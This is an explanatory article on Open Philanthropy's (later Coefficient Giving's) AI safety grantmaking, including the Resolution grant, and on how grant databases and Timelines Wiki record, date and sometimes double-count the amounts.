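In 2020 the staff had no concrete list of policy goals because their views were changing too quickly. By 2024 they were confident enough to publish their first request for governance proposals, which covered six subject areas. A later *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, covered areas including law, international coordination and technical governance. The 2025 grants list includes specific projects, such as $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips and $615,000 for cryptographic methods of auditing AI systems. It also includes $2.32 million for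 Global Shield, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and nearly $3 million in general support for GovAI in February, so research remained part of the strategy.

It is still uncertain whether the grants do more good than harm. Open Philanthropy did not foresee how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety rules in 2024. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had gone too far and contributed to the backlash. He noted that the first version of a Californian safety bill, which the governor eventually vetoed, had mobilised some influential opponents.

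The grants have also broadened in subject since the 2020 strategy, which concentrated on catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The programme funds research, policy and implementation, but not new AI health tools.

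### Resolution, ten years after MIRI

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving returned to theoretical safety research with a much larger grant than before. Resolution, a non-profit founded a month earlier and led by Geoffrey Irving, announced that it had received $160 million. Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

Resolution has a firm commitment of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. A chronology should give both figures. Part of the $108 million will go to safety researchers elsewhere and to shared infrastructure.

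Irving's team wants to use AI to speed up alignment theory, because the best models can now make real theoretical progress. It will also run small and medium-sized experiments, but will not train large models of its own. It aims to develop methods that give people more confidence in alignment, or to find out why this is so difficult. It is too early to judge the results.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had commissioned eight outside reviews before giving MIRI less than a third of 1% of that amount. The comparison is a little unfair, since the staff now have ten years of experience and AI has made some of this research more practical. They have also deliberately shortened their investigations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that a typical grant now needs approval from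 only one person besides its main investigator. In one case the staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions help if little time is left, but they leave less chance to catch mistakes, which now cost more.

### One funder's weight

Timelines Wiki names Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders of AI safety between 2013 and 2022. A refusal from such a funder can end a project, and even a small grant can be seen as a judgment of the recipient. Open Philanthropy's staff knew this when they set MIRI's grant at $500,000, an amount they chose partly for the message it would send.

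One reply is that Open Philanthropy has no single opinion to impose through its grants. It says it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. The MIRI grant supports this to some extent, since the staff doubted MIRI's approach but funded it anyway, partly for intellectual diversity. But the staff still decided how much funding to give for that purpose.

Open Philanthropy also says it often hesitates to provide too much of any one organisation's budget. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but admitted in 2017 that it was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' funding. Resolution starts with no other funder, though it hopes to find more.

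A third reply is that a growing share of the money comes from other donors, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that more were joining all the time. This reply is weaker for AI than for global health, because most of the outside money has gone to global health.

Independent funders are growing but are still much smaller than Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Resolution expects much more from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. That would make safety researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but more dependent on wealth from the companies whose systems they study.

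### Spending and the current fund

By March 2025, Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its technical safety work. It had struggled to hire senior people, and disappointing results from earlier grants had kept it cautious for too long. It had just invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical research. Demand was evidently much greater than that, since technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

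Grants for technical safety, security and building the field totalled $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead. By September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it had committed $352 million in August.

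Existing grantees are getting much larger sums too. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received over the previous four.

Coefficient Giving now makes its AI grants through a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists the fund's three areas as technical safety, governance and policy, and "capacity building", which means training people and supporting the organisations they need. Open Philanthropy had already defined capacity building broadly enough to include information security and the economics of AI.

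## How grant databases feed the chronology

Timelines Wiki can leave most of Open Philanthropy's grants out of a history because two databases record them. One is on the funder's own website. The other is Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, which copies grant lists from many donors into a single format. Both are useful for checking a row, but an editor can still get the wrong amount or year even after reading them correctly.

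### The funder's own list

An entry in the grants database gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and month, and usually links to a page about the grant's purpose. Some early pages were long essays that set out the staff's doubts, but many later ones are only a sentence or two.

Not every amount represents a single grant made in dollars. Open Philanthropy recommended 3,665,000 Norwegian kroner over two years to an animal protection group for its work on fish welfare, which it converted to about $333,554. An editor who converts the kroner at another date will get a different figure. Open Philanthropy also combined six grants, totaling $20,000, to the winning teams in an AI safety hackathon into one entry, so there are fewer entries than grants.

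Open Philanthropy sometimes changes an amount after publishing it. In November 2019 it added money to its February grant to MIRI and replaced the figure on the page with the new total, $2,652,500. MIRI later valued the second half of this grant at about $1.06 million, which suggests that the original award was about $2.1 million and the addition roughly half a million. Anyone who copied the entry before November has the smaller figure, and an import that looks only for new grants would not correct it.

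The database also leaves out most agreements with contractors, so it might not include payments for outside reviews like those Open Philanthropy commissioned before its first grant to MIRI. The missing sums are probably small compared with the grants, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what the funder spends on its own research.

### The Donations List Website

Rice designed the site's first tables and supplied the first rows in January 2017, for $155. The site covers foundations as well as individual donors, mostly people in the effective altruism movement and the overlapping rationality community.

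Naik's payment log, *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, shows how an import works. For the Gates Foundation, Rice started with grant data that the foundation had published in a standard format for aid spending. Rice's code converted the data into SQL database commands that added the grants to the site. Rice spent much of 2018 on similar work for other donors. The log also lists $300 for a batch of work in July 2017 that included merging duplicate recipients. Without merging, a charity listed under two names would have two separate totals.

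Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*, published in August 2018, describes what the site adds to the original lists. Every donor, every recipient, and every pair of the two has its own page. The page for a pair lists all the donations between them and the documents that mention both. Readers can filter most pages by cause. The site also records who influenced a donation, with pages for people such as Chloe Cockburn, who ran Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants.

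Other fields hold the intended length of a grant in months and notes on the original currency. The table of donors also includes notes, as shown in a query that Rice posted on GitHub in 2019 under the username riceissa. According to the note on one couple, their target of giving away half their income was probably a compromise, because one wanted to give a little less and the other a little more.

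Rice used the site to look for money that reached MIRI from Open Philanthropy indirectly, through other organisations or donors who worked at them. A combined database is useful for this, but a chain of payments can mislead. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received $403,890 from Open Philanthropy in July 2017 and announced a $100,000 grant to MIRI in September. The July money was for BERI's core staff and its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so it would be wrong to assume that any of it went to MIRI.

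One reader of the tutorial said the site was the first source that let them trace fairly accurately who was ultimately funding their work.

The site's makers acknowledge its faults. Rice called the updating schedule "somewhat arbitrary" and said that the same cause could appear under several labels, which would split its total. Naik warns that the site is still preliminary and that not all of the data have been vetted for accuracy. Rice's code is on GitHub, so readers can check how a figure got from the funder's list to the site, but they can't use it to find mistakes in the list itself.

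### From a database entry to a row

The documented link between the two projects is a division of labour in which the Donations List Website keeps full lists and Timelines Wiki covers significant events. Timelines Wiki suggests comparing its MIRI timeline with MIRI's page on the Donations List Website to see the difference.

The database could also give an editor a reading list, though much of it would be useless for a timeline. The Donations List Website lists a document under every organisation that its editors tag. A post about where Animal Charity Evaluators staff were giving in 2017 appears on MIRI's page because one person mentioned MIRI in one sentence.

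Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a July 2017 grant in a row with the usual date and footnote, the type "Financial", the amount and a short quotation about the grant's purpose. The table has no column for the length of a grant, so readers learn it only if an editor mentions it in the text.

### Paid work on Open Philanthropy's data

Rice's Wikipedia tables were a first version of this system and had some of the same problems. In July 2016, two of the eight grants that Rice added were "delayed grants". A month later, Naik paid an extra $10 because a change of format had made the update harder. In February 2017, Rice added 13 grants to Open Philanthropy's table and nine to Good Ventures'. One grant was on both lists, so anyone who added the two tables together would have counted it twice.

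Peter Hurford, who later co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, paid Rice $75 for a table of Open Philanthropy's relationship disclosures. These statements on grant pages described personal or professional ties between the funder's staff and a grantee, such as Karnofsky's ties to two OpenAI researchers. Rice designed the table, entered the data and wrote the code to display the amounts by type of disclosure and year. No other donor on the site had such data in 2018.

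Rice finished the table on 12 August 2017. Naik wrote about Open Philanthropy's change of disclosure policy on 30 August, and the 2018 tutorial describes the table as dating from before the funder stopped announcing disclosures. The table was therefore out of date almost immediately. It is still a useful record of the earlier years, but a lack of disclosures after 2017 is not evidence that staff had fewer ties to grantees.

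Rice also copied Open Philanthropy's forecasts to PredictionBook that August. The staff sometimes published predictions about how a grant would turn out, each with a probability. Naik paid a base fee of $30, plus $40 for two-way predictions and $4 for more complex ones. The forecasts would let someone check years later whether a grant had gone as the staff expected, which a timeline doesn't normally record.

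The funder's name changes created more work. Rice improved the site's handling of renamed donors in May 2020 but didn't finish removing "Project" from this donor's name until June 2021. The funder had dropped the word in late 2019, so for about a year and a half, a search for the new name could have missed the right page.

### Following MIRI's 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy's grant page gives the total of its 2020 grant to MIRI as $7,703,750. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy saw much the same arguments for and against supporting MIRI as before. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee's members reviewed the page but did not write it. MIRI's staff also reviewed it before publication. The page is therefore good evidence for the amount but weaker evidence for what each member thought.

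Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the same grant, with an award date of February 2020, but gives the amount as $6,243,750, a difference of $1,460,000.

MIRI (2020) explained the gap when it announced the grant on 27 April. About $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders, and a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, made the other $1.46 million possible. Delo had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work on the long-term future. The Good Ventures figure therefore looks like a correct record of one donor's share.

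MIRI later added to its announcement that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership. It is unclear whether Delo had already paid the $1.46 million, another donor replaced it, or MIRI received less than it announced. A careful editor would note in the timeline row that the attribution to Delo is what MIRI reported at the time, and would mention the later decision.

The right amount depends on what an editor is trying to count:

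| What to count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything Open Philanthropy recommended | $7,703,750 |
| The main funders' share | $6,243,750 |
| The share MIRI linked to Delo | $1,460,000 |
| Yearly average over the two-year term | $3,851,875 |
| Yearly average including the rest of the 2019 grant | About $4.38 million |

The best figure for a history of Open Philanthropy is $7.7 million, because the row is about a decision by its staff and committee, while a history of Good Ventures should use $6.2 million. Importing both lists as separate donors would be the worst choice, since MIRI would then seem to have received $13.9 million. Rice treats Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single entry among the foundations that the Donations List Website tracks, which should help prevent this double counting.

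MIRI used an average of $4.38 million a year because it wanted to show how much of its budget Open Philanthropy would cover, which was roughly 60% for 2020 and 2021. It calculated the average by adding the $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant to the new grant and dividing by two. But the $1.06 million was all due in 2020, so if Open Philanthropy paid the new grant in equal halves, MIRI would have received about $4.9 million in 2020 and $3.9 million in 2021.

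This grant would clearly merit a row in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was the largest MIRI had received by then, and it falls within the period the timeline covers in detail, which runs up to November 2021.

### How dating changes a chart

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was for three years. A chart can count all $30 million in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made the award, or $10 million in each of three years. Suppose that the funder's other AI grants came to a steady $15 million a year:

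| Method | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year of award | $45 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Spread over the term | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |

AI funding seems to fall by two-thirds in 2018 when grants are counted by year of award, but it doesn't change when they are spread over their terms. The second method is also a simplification, because a three-year term that starts at the end of March 2017 runs into 2020. By calendar year, the $30 million would be $7.5 million in 2017, $10 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and $2.5 million in 2020.

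Listing each grant under its award year suits a history of the funder's decisions better, while spreading the money over the grant's term better shows how much a grantee had to spend each year. MIRI, for example, received no general-support grant in 2018, but it was in the middle of a three-year grant worth $1.25 million a year. In 2019, Rice began exploring charts based on the intended length of each grant, and returned to them in 2020 and 2021. These charts can work only for grants whose length someone has entered.

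Timelines Wiki generally leaves isolated statistics out of the full timeline unless they suddenly rise or fall. An editor who trusted the award-year chart could therefore add a row about a funding collapse that never happened.

Late posting causes a similar error at the end of a chart. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a grant in February 2020, but its public page about the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), dates from April. At the end of March, the database would have shown no 2020 grant to MIRI.

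Suppose that a funder awards $10 million every month and posts each grant two months later. At the end of December, its list has $120 million for the previous year but only $100 million for the current one, so spending seems to have fallen by 17%. If the funder had increased its grants by 20%, to $12 million a month, the chart would show no growth. The simplest precaution is to leave the newest year off the chart, or mark it as incomplete, until a few months after it ends.

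### The databases in 2026

The funder's own list is more current than the Donations List Website and includes grants from 2025. The last logged payment for work on the website was $10.74 in June 2022, for reviewing scripts that monitor foundations' grants, though the log runs to March 2024. Naik may have updated the site without paying anyone, but an editor shouldn't rely on it for recent grants without checking. This is a serious limitation for AI, where the funder's spending has risen sharply in recent years.

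The move to the Coefficient Giving website also broke at least one old link. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that the address of MIRI's 2019 grant page now leads to a page about Coefficient Giving's funds, without the grant's details. Older timeline footnotes may have the same problem, since many probably cite the funder's grant pages.

An archived copy of the original page is the safest replacement. Good Ventures has its own pages for many of the same grants, but its figure for MIRI's 2020 grant is $1.46 million lower than the one in the row, so citing that page would leave the row's figure unsupported.
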